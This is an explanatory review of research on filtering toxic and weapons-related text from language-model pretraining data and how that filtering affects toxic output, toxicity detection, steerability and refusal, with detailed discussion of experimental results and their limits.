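# Filtering harmful text from pretraining data and its effect on recognizing and refusing harm

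## What filters remove, and what recognizing harm requires

Pretraining data filtering means removing unwanted text from the corpus on which a developer first trains a language model. Developers have long filtered out insults, hate speech and pornography, and some now also remove technical material about weapons. In both cases, they do so because a model has trouble reproducing what was never in its training text. Skeptics suspect that a model trained on little harmful text may be poor at telling it from harmless text, and that developers may then struggle to get the model to refuse harmful requests.

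A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens before it. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model processes billions of tokens, mostly from web pages, and training adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This procedure does not label pages as admirable or vile. The resulting base model continues any text it receives in the same vein, so a racist opening tends to get a racist continuation.

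Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good answers. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, describe this step as building on the general knowledge from pretraining. Post-training also includes refusal training, in which the developer adds dangerous requests paired with short refusals.

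### How a filter decides

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, counted eight kinds of harm-reducing filter in 55 technical reports and found that most developers do not release the code needed to repeat the filtering. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) lists three main methods for filtering toxic text. Developers can block certain web addresses, block documents that contain listed words, or use a classifier, a smaller program trained on labelled examples, to identify toxic text.

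Most experiments in this field use classifiers to filter text. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) used the Perspective API, a classifier trained on online comments that people had marked for obscenity, insults, threats or attacks on identity. It scores each document from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely), and the developer deletes every document that scores above a chosen threshold. On C4, a corpus of English web pages, a threshold of 0.95 left 98% of the text, 0.7 left 86%, and 0.3 left 61%.

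Lowering a filter's threshold removes more harmful text but also more harmless text, because their scores overlap. Unmistakable abuse scores near 1, while mildly worded abuse falls in the middle, along with novels full of swearing and court reports that quote threats. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a medical article on suicide prevention that a filter flags for the word "self-harm". The paper uses the term "topical" for pages like this, which discuss a harm without promoting it.

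A filter's performance is measured by precision, the share of deleted documents that were harmful, and recall, the share of harmful documents that were deleted. Lowering the deletion threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Mendu and colleagues tested the Perspective API on 491 web pages that two experts had labelled. At a threshold of 0.4, its precision was 0.80 and its recall was 0.51, so a fifth of the pages it flagged were not toxic and it missed about half of the toxic pages. The test set deliberately included many difficult pages, so the figures would differ for a whole web corpus.

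The problem is worse because toxic pages are rare on the web. Mendu and colleagues estimate that toxic pages make up 2.1 to 4.1% of the large web corpora, and topical pages 3.4 to 10.6%. Filtering with the Perspective API at a threshold of 0.3 deletes 39% of C4. Even if the filter caught every toxic page, about nine-tenths of the deleted text would be harmless by their definition. The comparison is rough because the API also counts profanity alone as toxic, but no plausible adjustment would make most of the deleted text abusive.

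Filters also remove harmless text unevenly. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters over sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, a widely used list of sexual words accounted for 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people, compared with 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two annotators reviewed a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged, but the sample over-represented disputed cases, so this is not a general error rate. Filters of this kind follow vocabulary more closely than harm, and the same four also let through 2,948 sentences that a separate safety model classed as toxic or demeaning.

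Some filters target dangerous knowledge. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored documents for information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and deleted those above a threshold. When they filtered too aggressively, the main loss was in harmless chemistry and biology. Researchers call the subject a filter is meant to remove the forget domain, and the subjects it is meant to leave intact the retain domain. The damage tends to occur in the parts of the retain domain closest to the forget domain.

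In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) screened pretraining documents with a word list, which takes little compute, before running a classifier. Documents with two or more listed terms, such as "pathogen", went to the classifier, and the rest stayed in the corpus without further checks. In their strictest version, they skipped the classifier and deleted every document the list flagged, 8.42% of the total, because they preferred losing harmless text to keeping hazardous text.

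All of these filters remove whole documents. Token filtering acts only on the offending words and leaves the rest of the page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, applied it to medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The model either reads the medical words without being trained to predict them, or gets a blank placeholder instead. This can be much more precise than removing documents. Their document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were about medicine.

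### Four abilities

Discussions of filtering often conflate four questions about a model: whether it produces harmful text, whether it recognizes such text, whether instructions can change its behavior, and whether it refuses harmful requests. The same questions are separate for a content moderator who removes racial abuse from a social network. She has to know the slurs, including the coded ones, or she will leave them up, but knowing them doesn't determine whether she writes abuse herself. Her employer may or may not be able to change her conduct by instruction, for example by asking her to leave up a slur that members of a group use among themselves. She also may or may not decline if somebody asks her to write an insult.

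Suppose a content moderator never uses slurs. She may have grown up without hearing any, in which case she will also miss many in her work. She may have known them all and stopped using them when asked, in which case she still recognizes them as well as before. Or she may have taken a course that explained what made each of a thousand examples abusive, and become both more careful in her own speech and better at her job. Her language is equally clean in all three cases, so we can't tell from it how well she moderates.

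For language models, the four abilities are production, recognition, controllability and refusal. Production is writing harmful text, which toxicity filters are meant to reduce. Recognition is telling that a text or a request is harmful, whatever the model does next. Longpre and colleagues measured production and recognition separately because some applications need a model that does not write toxic text, while content moderation needs one that can find it. Controllability is how far prompting, later training or direct interference with the model's internals can change its behavior, and how much this weakens its other abilities. Refusal is declining a request.

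Refusal draws on recognition but is distinct from it. A model can recognize that a request is dangerous and still comply, or refuse every request without recognizing harm in any of them. Ignorance is distinct from both. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* announcement points out that a model that does not know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help a bomb-maker, even if it never refuses.

Some evidence from inside models suggests that the production of harmful text and the refusal of harmful requests can change independently. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that pruning (deleting) parameters involved in harmful answers reduced harmful output. Refusals rose in safety-trained models but fell in models without safety training.

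### Two kinds of filter, two claims

Toxicity filters target a manner of speaking, such as insults, hatred, obscenity and threats, while knowledge filters target facts and methods. A sneer at immigrants contains no information worth hiding, and a protocol for growing a virus may be polite. Existing tools do not always separate the two. For example, the toxic class used by Mendu and colleagues includes both racist propaganda and detailed guides to fraud. But the argument about the downsides of filtering depends on this distinction.

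Jeff Wu's *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021), an informal essay about racist text, is an early statement of filtering's suspected drawback. Wu compares training a model to raising a child, though he calls the comparison very imperfect. Parents who want an anti-racist child, he argues, should teach the child about racism and how to oppose it, which sheltering does not do. He suggests that developers might similarly let pretraining supply the knowledge and use fine-tuning to teach the behavior. He also expected filtering to work less well over time, as better models learned to infer the intent behind a racist essay from other kinds of text.

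One claim about toxicity filters is that a model pretrained on less toxic text produces less of it, but is worse at recognizing it and harder to steer away from it. A similar claim about knowledge filters is that a model pretrained without text on a hazardous subject knows less about it, but is worse at noticing when a request concerns that subject and harder to train to refuse. Rathi and Radford cite Wu's essay for this concern about knowledge filters, although the essay is about racism and does not discuss weapons.

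The claim that a model must understand harm in order to resist it needs its own evidence. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that filtering affects toxicity and scientific knowledge differently. Toxicity is a propensity that requires no precise knowledge, since a cruel sentence can consist entirely of ordinary words. Scientific knowledge is exact and comes from a small part of the corpus, so a filter can remove it. On this view, the claim holds for propensities such as toxicity but not for factual knowledge.

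Rathi and Radford's explanation is that judging whether a sentence is toxic requires a model to distinguish two uses of the same words, which it has seen almost entirely in harmless settings. Noticing a question about a filtered subject may only require separating familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is much easier. If they are right, a knowledge filter could even leave a signal that refusal training can easily use.

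Neither argument disproves the second claim. Somebody who wants a dangerous method can ask for it in plain words. A broad filter may also delete the policy papers and news reports that explain why a subject is dangerous, which might be what a model needs to recognize a harmful request. Unfamiliar vocabulary marks a whole subject, but a useful assistant has to distinguish between requests within that subject, answering the student who asks how vaccines work and refusing the person who asks how to make a virus spread faster. Refusal selectivity is how well a model refuses hazardous requests while still answering similar harmless ones. Over-refusal is refusing harmless requests.

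### What the experiments measure

Researchers most often test recognition by fine-tuning models as classifiers. They take several base models that differ only in their pretraining data, train each on the same labelled examples of toxic and harmless text, and measure its accuracy on new examples. Because the fine-tuning is identical, any systematic difference in accuracy must come from pretraining, as Longpre and colleagues note. The test measures what a model can recognize after fine-tuning, which may be more than it recognizes without it.

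A linear probe is a simple classifier that can be fitted without retraining the model. It takes a weighted sum of a layer's activations, the numbers that layer produces while the model processes text, and compares the sum with a cutoff. Rathi and Radford fitted probes to tell medical tokens from others, trying one layer after another. A successful probe shows that the distinction is present in the activations, but the model's behavior may not depend on it.

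Steering changes a model's behavior by shifting its activations while it writes. In a common version, the experimenter averages the activations for toxic text and for harmless text separately, then uses the difference between the two averages as the direction for shifting the model away from toxicity. A small shift makes a controllable model less toxic, but a model that needs a large shift may lose fluency while its output is still toxic.

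The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. It means little by itself, because a model that refuses everything scores 100%. Careful experiments therefore report separate rates for hazardous and harmless requests.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. These requests are often worded to get round the model's training. When a filter has removed harmful knowledge from the pretraining data, the meaning of the rate depends on how answers are graded. If the grader counts any attempt to comply, the rate measures the model's willingness. If only correct and useful answers count, a model can look safe because it lacks the knowledge, even if it never refuses.

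The usual test of knowledge itself is WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions used as a proxy for knowledge relevant to bioweapons. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%.

The evidence on the two claims comes from several kinds of study. Experiments that pretrain matched models with and without a filter can trace a difference to the data, but they are expensive, so the models are small (1.5 billion parameters for Longpre and colleagues, 6.9 billion for O'Brien and colleagues). Probes and interventions on a model's internals can show what recognition and refusal depend on, and so why a filter might or might not affect them. The most direct test of the second claim is refusal training on models that never learned the hazardous subject, especially when the harmless questions closely resemble the hazardous ones. Experiments that label or rewrite harmful text can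 show whether a model benefits from training on such text when it is marked as harmful. Released models and the safety classifiers built around them are closest to actual use, but their developers change so many things at once that a difference between two of them rarely has a single explanation.

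## Toxicity filters and the accuracy of toxicity detectors

The claim that toxicity filters weaken detection rests mainly on experiments by Longpre and colleagues. They pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each, varying one property of the training data at a time, such as its age, its sources or the filter applied to it. About half of the models are relevant to toxicity filters. Stricter filtering did lower detection scores, but the loss was small for most filters, and its cause is less certain.

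### The experiment

Longpre and colleagues used the Perspective API to filter two corpora at five thresholds from 0.95 to 0.3. One was C4, without the word-list filter that its creators had used. The other was the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including books, biomedical papers, computer code and web pages. The strictest threshold left 60% of the Pile and nearly the same share of C4. They also tried the word list on its own.

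Longpre and colleagues trained another model on C4 data that had gone through an inverse toxicity filter, which removes the least toxic documents. They removed everything with a toxicity score below 0.06, about 8% of the text, so toxic text made up a slightly larger share of what was left.

To test detection, they fine-tuned each model separately on three labelled datasets. Social Bias Frames covers offensive posts and the stereotypes they imply. ToxiGen covers subtle and implicit hostility to minority groups. DynaHate contains text that people wrote in successive rounds to fool a hate-speech classifier, and the experiment used the test sets from rounds 3 and 4.

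The score is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance, in percent, that a model ranks a randomly chosen toxic example above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50 and a perfect ranking gives 100. The last column of the table below measures how often models produce toxic text. Longpre and colleagues gave each model harmless opening lines, sampled 25 continuations of each, and counted how often the Perspective API rated at least one of them toxic.

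| Filter on C4 | Text kept | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate 3 | DynaHate 4 | Average | Harmless prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (below 0.06 removed) | 92% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 90.1 | 49.6% |
| None | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | 88.9 | 41.8% |
| 0.95 | 98% | 90.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 83.4 | 88.3 | 41.9% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 90.4 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 83.9 | 88.1 | 40.3% |
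| 0.7 | 86% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 | 87.5 | 34.8% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 | 87.3 | 30.0% |
| 0.3 | 61% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | 84.3 | 19.8% |
| Word list | 79% | 89.8 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 87.3 | 31.8% |

### How much detection fell

Toxicity filters with thresholds of 0.5 or above lower the average detection score by at most 1.6 points, and the 0.5 filter deletes a quarter of C4. The strictest filter lowers it by 4.6 points, nearly all of which comes from DynaHate. On round 4 of DynaHate, the score drops from 84.2 to 75.6. Given a toxic text and a harmless one, the unfiltered model rates the harmless text as more toxic about 16 times in 100, and the model trained with the strictest filter does so about 24 times. Longpre and colleagues report an overall fall of 5.2%, which is an average of relative changes, not a drop in points.

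The same threshold of 0.3 lowered scores less on the Pile. The unfiltered Pile model scored between 84.1 and 90.8 on the four tests. Filtering removed almost the same share of text as on C4, but the average loss was 2.4 points and the largest was 3.4. The 8.6-point drop on C4 comes from a single model and has no match on the Pile, so it is not good evidence of a toxicity filter's typical effect.

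The ToxiGen score fell by only 0.9 points on either corpus. This is odd because, if exposure to toxic text teaches a model to detect toxicity, one might expect subtle hostility to become the hardest kind to detect after filtering. A plausible reason for the small drop is that the Perspective API mostly catches open abuse. Subtle hostility gets a low score and stays in the corpus at every threshold, so the filtered models may have been trained on nearly as much of it as the others.

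Filtering changed how often the model produced toxic text far more than how well it recognized it. The strictest filter reduced the share of harmless prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation from 41.8% to 19.8%, and the share of toxic prompts that did so from 84.6% to 55.0%. At a threshold of 0.5, the share for harmless prompts fell by more than a quarter, while detection fell by 1.6 points. That looks like a good trade-off for a company that wants a polite chatbot and will never use the model as a moderator.

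Longpre and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice based on the same numbers. Since later training can also curb toxic output, they recommend that developers prioritize recognition during pretraining, and that anyone building a toxicity detector use an inverse filter. The inverse filter gave better detection than any toxicity filter on all four tests, but it also raised the share of harmless prompts with a toxic continuation to 49.6%. Their advice is sound for a dedicated detector, which doesn't write text for the public. For a general assistant, it depends on how well later training removes the added toxicity, which they did not test in these experiments.

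### Quality filters and the choice of sources

The trade-off between producing less toxic text and recognizing toxicity depends on how the data is filtered. Longpre and colleagues also filtered C4 for quality, using a classifier that favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. Their strictest quality filter kept 46% of the corpus, and the resulting model had the best average detection score in the study, 90.3, against 88.8 for the unfiltered model in that comparison. (One caption in the paper describes the effect as a decrease, but the scores beside it and the main text show an increase.) The filtered model also produced toxic output for more of the harmless prompts, 44.7% compared with 41.8%.

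Quality filters may have this effect because they are poor at removing toxic text. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained two quality filters and measured how many of the sentences flagged by toxicity filters each one kept. A filter modelled on pages that Reddit users had recommended kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of the flagged ones, so the filtered text was more toxic on average than the original. If so, a quality filter raises both detection and toxic output for the same reason as an inverse toxicity filter.

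This account is incomplete, though. Longpre and colleagues found little difference in toxicity between the C4 documents that their classifier rated high and low quality. They also trained a model without the highest-quality text. It produced more toxic continuations than the unfiltered model and scored 0.9 points lower on average at detecting toxicity, so a model that generates more toxic text is not necessarily better at recognizing it.

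Removing whole sources from the Pile had effects similar to those of toxicity filtering. The average detection score fell by 1.1 points without books, 1.3 without OpenWeb (pages linked from Reddit), and 1.7 without Common Crawl. Removing these sources also reduced toxic output more than removing any of the others did. Books and web pages contained the most toxic text in the collection, and novels in particular combine well-edited prose with swearing and sex.

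### Less text, or less toxic text?

Deleting toxic documents makes the corpus smaller, and a model trained on less text is usually weaker. If the smaller corpus fully explained the drop in performance, deleting the same amount of any other text would cause the same drop.

The amount of text removed cannot alone explain the results. The inverse filter removed more of C4 than the filters with thresholds of 0.95 and 0.9, yet it raised the average score by 1.2 points, while they lowered it by 0.6 and 0.8. The strictest quality filter removed more than half of the corpus and produced the best detector. On the Pile, removing computer code cut 19% of the text and slightly improved detection, while removing books cut 7% and made detection worse.

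All the models, filtered or not, trained for the same 88,064 steps. Each step used 4,096 passages of 512 tokens, for a total of about 185 billion tokens. When the corpus was smaller than that, the model trained on parts of it more than once. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, counted 198 billion tokens in C4 without its word-list filter. Keeping 61% of that would leave about 120 billion, so the model with the strictest toxicity filter made about one and a half passes over its corpus. This estimate is rough because the two teams counted tokens differently and Longpre and colleagues had also removed duplicates. But this much repetition should do little damage. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes experiments in which training on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as training on fresh text.

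An objection that is harder to dismiss is that toxic documents may be useful for reasons unrelated to their toxicity. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents in C4 were about 2.5 times the usual length and scored higher for quality than documents with low toxicity. Filtering them out may therefore weaken the model at everything, including toxicity detection. The question-answering results are consistent with this. As the threshold on C4 went from 0.9 to 0.5, average performance on questions unrelated to toxicity fell by 0.7%, then 1.2%, then 2.0%, while toxicity detection fell by 0.9%, 1.6% and 1.8%. The inverse filter improved them by 1.7% and 1.4% respectively.

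These percentages come from different measures, so their closeness proves little. They show no clear sign that moderate filters damage detection specifically. There is such a sign at the strictest threshold, where detection fell by 5.2% and question answering by 2.7%. The two abilities also responded somewhat differently to the quality filters. The mildest filter gave the largest gain in question answering, 2.5%, and left detection unchanged, while the strictest gave the largest gain in detection and little in question answering. Testing the same models on an unrelated classification task, such as telling good film reviews from bad ones, would distinguish between the explanations better than question answering does.

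The same difficulty affects an earlier measurement. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 filtered with the Perspective API. The strictest filter kept only 22% of the documents. They then compared how well linear probes fitted to the filtered and unfiltered models detected toxic comments. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.78 for the unfiltered model and 0.73 for the filtered one.

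This result agrees with the later finding and comes from a different method, but the filtered model had also become worse in general. It predicted ordinary C4 text about as well as an unfiltered model with less than a third of its parameters, and its accuracy on a test of predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Some of the lost ability was specific to toxic text, since the model's prediction error rose by 34% on the most toxic documents and by 7% on the least toxic. It is impossible to say how much of the fall in F1 comes from this specific loss and how much from the model's general weakness.

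### What filters remove along with the abuse

Several studies from 2021 suggest that filtering could also harm detection, because toxicity filters delete a good deal of harmless text that resembles insults, such as a gay man writing about his own life or a historian quoting a slur. A detector has to be able to tell such text apart from real insults.

Dodge and colleagues examined the word list used to filter C4, which removed about 8% of documents and 21% of tokens. The share of tokens is probably higher because a long document has more chances to contain a listed word. The list disproportionately removed text in African American English and discussions of gay and transgender people. More recent filters have not solved this problem, and they differ greatly in what they remove. When Stranisci and colleagues ran several filters over the same sentences mentioning Central Americans, a list of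 sexual words flagged 99.3% of them and a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities flagged 0.4%.

Welbl and colleagues measured the effect in the trained model. Their unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and male actors equally well. The model trained on filtered text predicted both less well, with a larger decline for actresses. Among the ethnic groups they compared, the unfiltered model was best at predicting text about Hispanic Americans, and filtering worsened its predictions most for that group. Filtering also worsened predictions more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in the English that the researchers associated with white Americans.

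Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same pattern using a different method. They took GPT-2, which OpenAI had already trained, and made it less toxic by training it further on clean comments or by intervening while it generated text. They did not filter pretraining data, although reviews sometimes cite their paper as evidence about such filtering, as Wang and colleagues do. One of the detoxification methods doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, and raised it by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

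They blame the labelled data used to train toxicity classifiers. Annotators who do not know African American English often mistake it for abuse. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear more often in toxic examples than in harmless ones, and a classifier learns to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity. A pretraining filter built on such a classifier would make the same errors when selecting text for the corpus.

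Filters also remove text that argues against hatred. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, wrote short hateful statements, added each one to the beginning of every document, and used a language model to calculate the statement's probability in that position. A high probability suggested that the document expressed similar views. Eleven people then read samples of the text. Of the documents that the method marked for removal, 9.4% were harmful, 83% were harmless, and 5.9% explained or opposed hateful views. Such explanations and rebuttals made up only 0.8% of the documents that the method would keep, so they were about seven times as common among the documents it would remove. Ngo and colleagues did not measure the loss of text by or about minorities, but their result matters for recognizing harm, because an essay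 on why a slogan is racist is among the most useful texts for training a future detector.

Once this material is removed, the remaining pretraining data may mention a group mainly in the small amount of hostile text that the filter missed, or hardly at all. Fine-tuning on labelled comments could then teach the model to flag the group's name. The model would wrongly flag harmless posts by and about minorities, and an overall score could hide these errors. This link between deleted text and false alarms is an inference, because these studies measured how well models predicted or wrote text about each group, not how accurately they moderated it.

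### How firm the result is

Longpre and colleagues trained only one model for each setting because pretraining is expensive, so chance could account for some of the differences. Their two sets of scores for unfiltered C4, one reported alongside the toxicity filters and one alongside the quality filters, allow a rough check. The two scores are 91.2 and 93.1 on Social Bias Frames, and 89.0 and 87.4 on round 3 of DynaHate. A difference of less than two points on a single dataset is therefore weak evidence that a filter had an effect. The inverse filter's score of 93.2 on Social Bias Frames is 2.0 points above one baseline and 0.1 above the other.

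The averages are steadier. The two baselines average 88.9 and 88.8, and the inverse filter beats both by more than a point. The ordering of the models is even stronger evidence, because on both C4 and the Pile the average falls at every step from no filter to the strictest. If filtering made no difference, six models would fall in exactly that order only once in 720 attempts on each corpus. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the direction of the effect, though the size of any single loss is uncertain.

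Longpre and colleagues measured the deficit that remained after fine-tuning each model for 10,000 steps on labelled examples, in batches of 128. A developer with better or more varied examples might close the gap, while one who simply asks a model whether a comment is toxic, without fine-tuning, might face a wider one. The researchers suspect that results with and without fine-tuning would be strongly correlated, but they did not test models by prompting alone.

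The experiments also used a single toxicity classifier, the Perspective API, both to select the text to delete and to score the models' output. The fall in toxic output is therefore partly a fall in the kinds of text that the API flags. The detection tests avoid this circularity because their labels come from separate datasets. Welbl and colleagues had people rate the continuations that the API scored as most toxic. After strong filtering and other detoxification, the raters judged most of these to be harmless. Of the continuations from their most strictly filtered model that the API rated as toxic, 30% contained the word "gay".

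A different classifier would have removed different text, however. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran three classifiers on the same web sentences. The Perspective API flagged 459, a tool called Profanity Check flagged 2,155, and a classifier used to clean the Dolma corpus flagged 2,649. Profanity Check flagged only 36% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. The word-list filter provides some evidence that the effect on detection doesn't depend heavily on the choice of filter. Although it works quite differently from the Perspective API, it lowered average detection by 1.6 points on C4 and 1.4 on the Pile, about as much as the API did at a threshold of 0.5.

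Model size is the largest unknown. Current models have far more than 1.5 billion parameters. The effect of filtering could be smaller in a bigger model, which may learn enough about hatred from the little that a filter misses, or larger, because the model may also learn more from the text that the filter deletes. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) supports the second possibility for low-quality text. In its experiments, large models that trained for long enough benefited from text that standard filters would discard, and the results suggest that no existing filter is likely to beat unfiltered Common Crawl for such models. This casts doubt on whether the quality filters of Longpre and colleagues would still help a large model, but it does not show what a toxicity filter would do.

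No one appears to have directly replicated the finding at a larger scale in 2025 or 2026. Later papers mostly cite it without testing it again. The closest test is *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), which added text from the forum 4chan to a clean corpus instead of filtering toxic text out.

Developers have continued to filter, often mildly. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open multilingual model whose developers removed the most toxic 5% of documents in each language, using classifiers they trained themselves. Longpre and colleagues removed about the same share of C4 with a threshold of 0.9, and average detection fell by 0.8 points. If the comparison holds across classifiers and model sizes, a filter of that strength makes a future toxicity detector only slightly less accurate. It also does little to reduce toxic output, since at that threshold the share of harmless prompts with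 a toxic continuation fell only from 41.8% to 40.3%.

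## Adding toxic text back: internal representation and control

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Kenneth Li and three colleagues measured how much of the toxicity a model picks up in pretraining can be removed afterwards, which Longpre and colleagues did not test. They added toxic text to a clean corpus, then tried several ways of making the resulting models less toxic. Before these interventions, a model trained on a moderate amount of toxic text wrote more of it than a model trained on clean text, but afterwards it wrote less. The difference after intervention ranged from slight to very large, depending on the method.

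### The models

Li and colleagues trained versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on mixtures of clean and toxic text. The clean text came from the filtered release of C4, and the toxic text from the anonymous forum 4chan. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, so the corpus grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each of the six mixtures, with different random seeds. They thought 25% was far too high for practical use but included it to make sure the best proportion fell within the range.

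This design avoids a weakness of deletion experiments, since none of the models lost any clean text. But the 0% models were still trained on some toxic text. If C4 is typical of the web corpora that Mendu and colleagues examined, its 20 billion tokens include at least 400 million from toxic pages.

Before trying to control the models, Li and colleagues tested how the added text had affected the models' other abilities. They gave each model four worked examples and asked it to answer yes or no to whether a passage from ToxiGen was toxic. Accuracy rose steadily with the share of 4chan text. Longpre and colleagues had tested detection only after fine-tuning, so this result extends their finding to models that are only prompted.

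Adding 4chan text hardly changed general ability. Average accuracy on eight standard tests was 51 or 52% for every mixture. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained on equal numbers of tokens scored 31.2% with no 4chan text, 32.8% when it made up 20% of the mixture, and 31.4% at 25%. Random guessing would score 25%, so these models showed little of the ability that MMLU measures.

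### Why a rare concept might be hard to steer

Li and colleagues propose an explanation based on how a network stores concepts. For every token OLMo-1B processes, each layer produces 1,024 activations, which one can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Researchers call a property the network represents, such as a hostile tone or the French language, a feature. Many features seem to correspond to directions in this space, and the further a point lies along a direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Researchers use linear probes to look for these directions and steering to push the activations along them.

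If all the directions were at right angles, pushing along one would leave the other features unchanged. But a space of M dimensions has room for only M directions at right angles to each other, and a language model probably represents far more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) set out the idea that a network can store the extra features by letting directions overlap, which they call superposition.

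Steering is less precise when the directions for different concepts overlap. For example, if the direction for toxicity lies at 60 degrees to the direction for medical vocabulary, moving the activations ten units away from toxicity also moves them five units away from medical vocabulary, because the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5. The model may then write worse about medicine. Li and colleagues suspected that in a model trained on clean text, the direction for toxicity overlaps with those for more common, unrelated concepts.

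They define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature. If feature *i* has the direction v_i, with length one, then

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, taken over every other feature *j*.

When v_i and v_j have length one, their dot product v_i · v_j is the cosine of the angle between them. An entanglement of 0 means the feature's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it is the same as or opposite to another feature's direction. The measure uses the absolute value because opposite directions interfere as much as identical ones, as when a push towards politeness also reduces rudeness.

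Some entanglement is unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions. For N features in M dimensions, a result called the Welch bound gives a minimum for the most entangled feature:

max E_i ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)).

With 12 features in 4 dimensions, the bound is √(8/44), or about 0.43. One can check this with a 12-by-12 table of the cosines between all pairs of directions. The directions have a total squared length of 12, and the sum of the squared cosines is smallest when that length is spread evenly over the four dimensions, three units in each. That minimum is 4 × 3², or 36. The 12 entries that compare a direction with itself equal 1, which leaves at least 24 for the other 132 entries. Their average square is therefore at least 24/132, or about 0.18, and the largest cosine in absolute value must be at least the square root of that, about 0.43.

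The bound allows some features to be less entangled than others. One feature's direction can be almost separate from the rest if the others overlap more with each other, so it matters for steering which features have the more separate directions.

Li and colleagues trained tiny transformers, the architecture that language models use, with only four dimensions. The training data came from three artificial sources, each of which cycled through the same four symbols in its own pattern. Each source contributed four distinct sequences, which gave the 12 features of the calculation. The researchers made one source rarer than the others by varying amounts and trained ten networks at each setting. The rare source's features were more entangled than the rest, but as its share of the data grew, their entanglement fell sharply towards the other features' average of about 0.8.

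Another small model, in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), gives the idea some support. A network without superposition stored only the most frequent features, which did not interfere with one another. Networks with strong superposition stored many more features in overlapping directions and made smaller errors overall. Being frequent can therefore give a feature a direction free of interference, at least in a network that leaves out rare features.

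The four-dimensional toy network is a poor guide to how crowded features are in a language model. The Welch bound never exceeds 1/√M, however many features there are. This limit is 0.03 for the 1,024 dimensions of OLMo-1B and about 0.13 for the 64 dimensions in each of its attention heads, which carry information from one token to another and through which Li and colleagues later steered the models. The limited number of dimensions therefore forces very little overlap between any two features in the real model. Toxicity may still be far more entangled than it has to be, as the features of the toy network were, and many slight overlaps can add up when steering is strong. Evidence from the real model is needed to tell whether this happens.

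### Frequency and linear representation

Some evidence on frequency comes from larger models and ordinary training data. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 25 kinds of fact, such as a country's capital or the instrument a musician plays. For each kind, they fitted a linear formula that turns the model's internal representation of the subject ("Miles Davis") into its representation of the answer ("trumpet"). They used the formula to edit the representation of Miles Davis to try to make the model say he played the guitar. The share of such edits that worked is a fairly direct measure of control.

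Edits worked best for the kinds of fact whose two terms often appeared close together in the training data. How often they did so had a correlation of 0.82 with edit success, higher than the frequency of either term alone. Edits succeeded more than 90% of the time, on average, once the two terms had appeared together about 1,000 times in the training data for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion parameters), and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. The stage of training made no difference, and facts above the threshold were already easy to edit after 41 billion tokens, the earliest stage the researchers tested.

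Li and colleagues present their work as an extension of this result, but the result does not transfer easily to toxicity. Merullo and colleagues did not vary how often facts appeared, so common facts may be easier to edit for some reason other than frequency. A capital city is also a much narrower concept than toxicity. Thresholds of a few thousand examples cannot explain why adding 4chan text would help, because the clean corpus must already contain far more toxic sentences than that. If frequency matters here, toxicity presumably needs many more examples because it takes so many forms.

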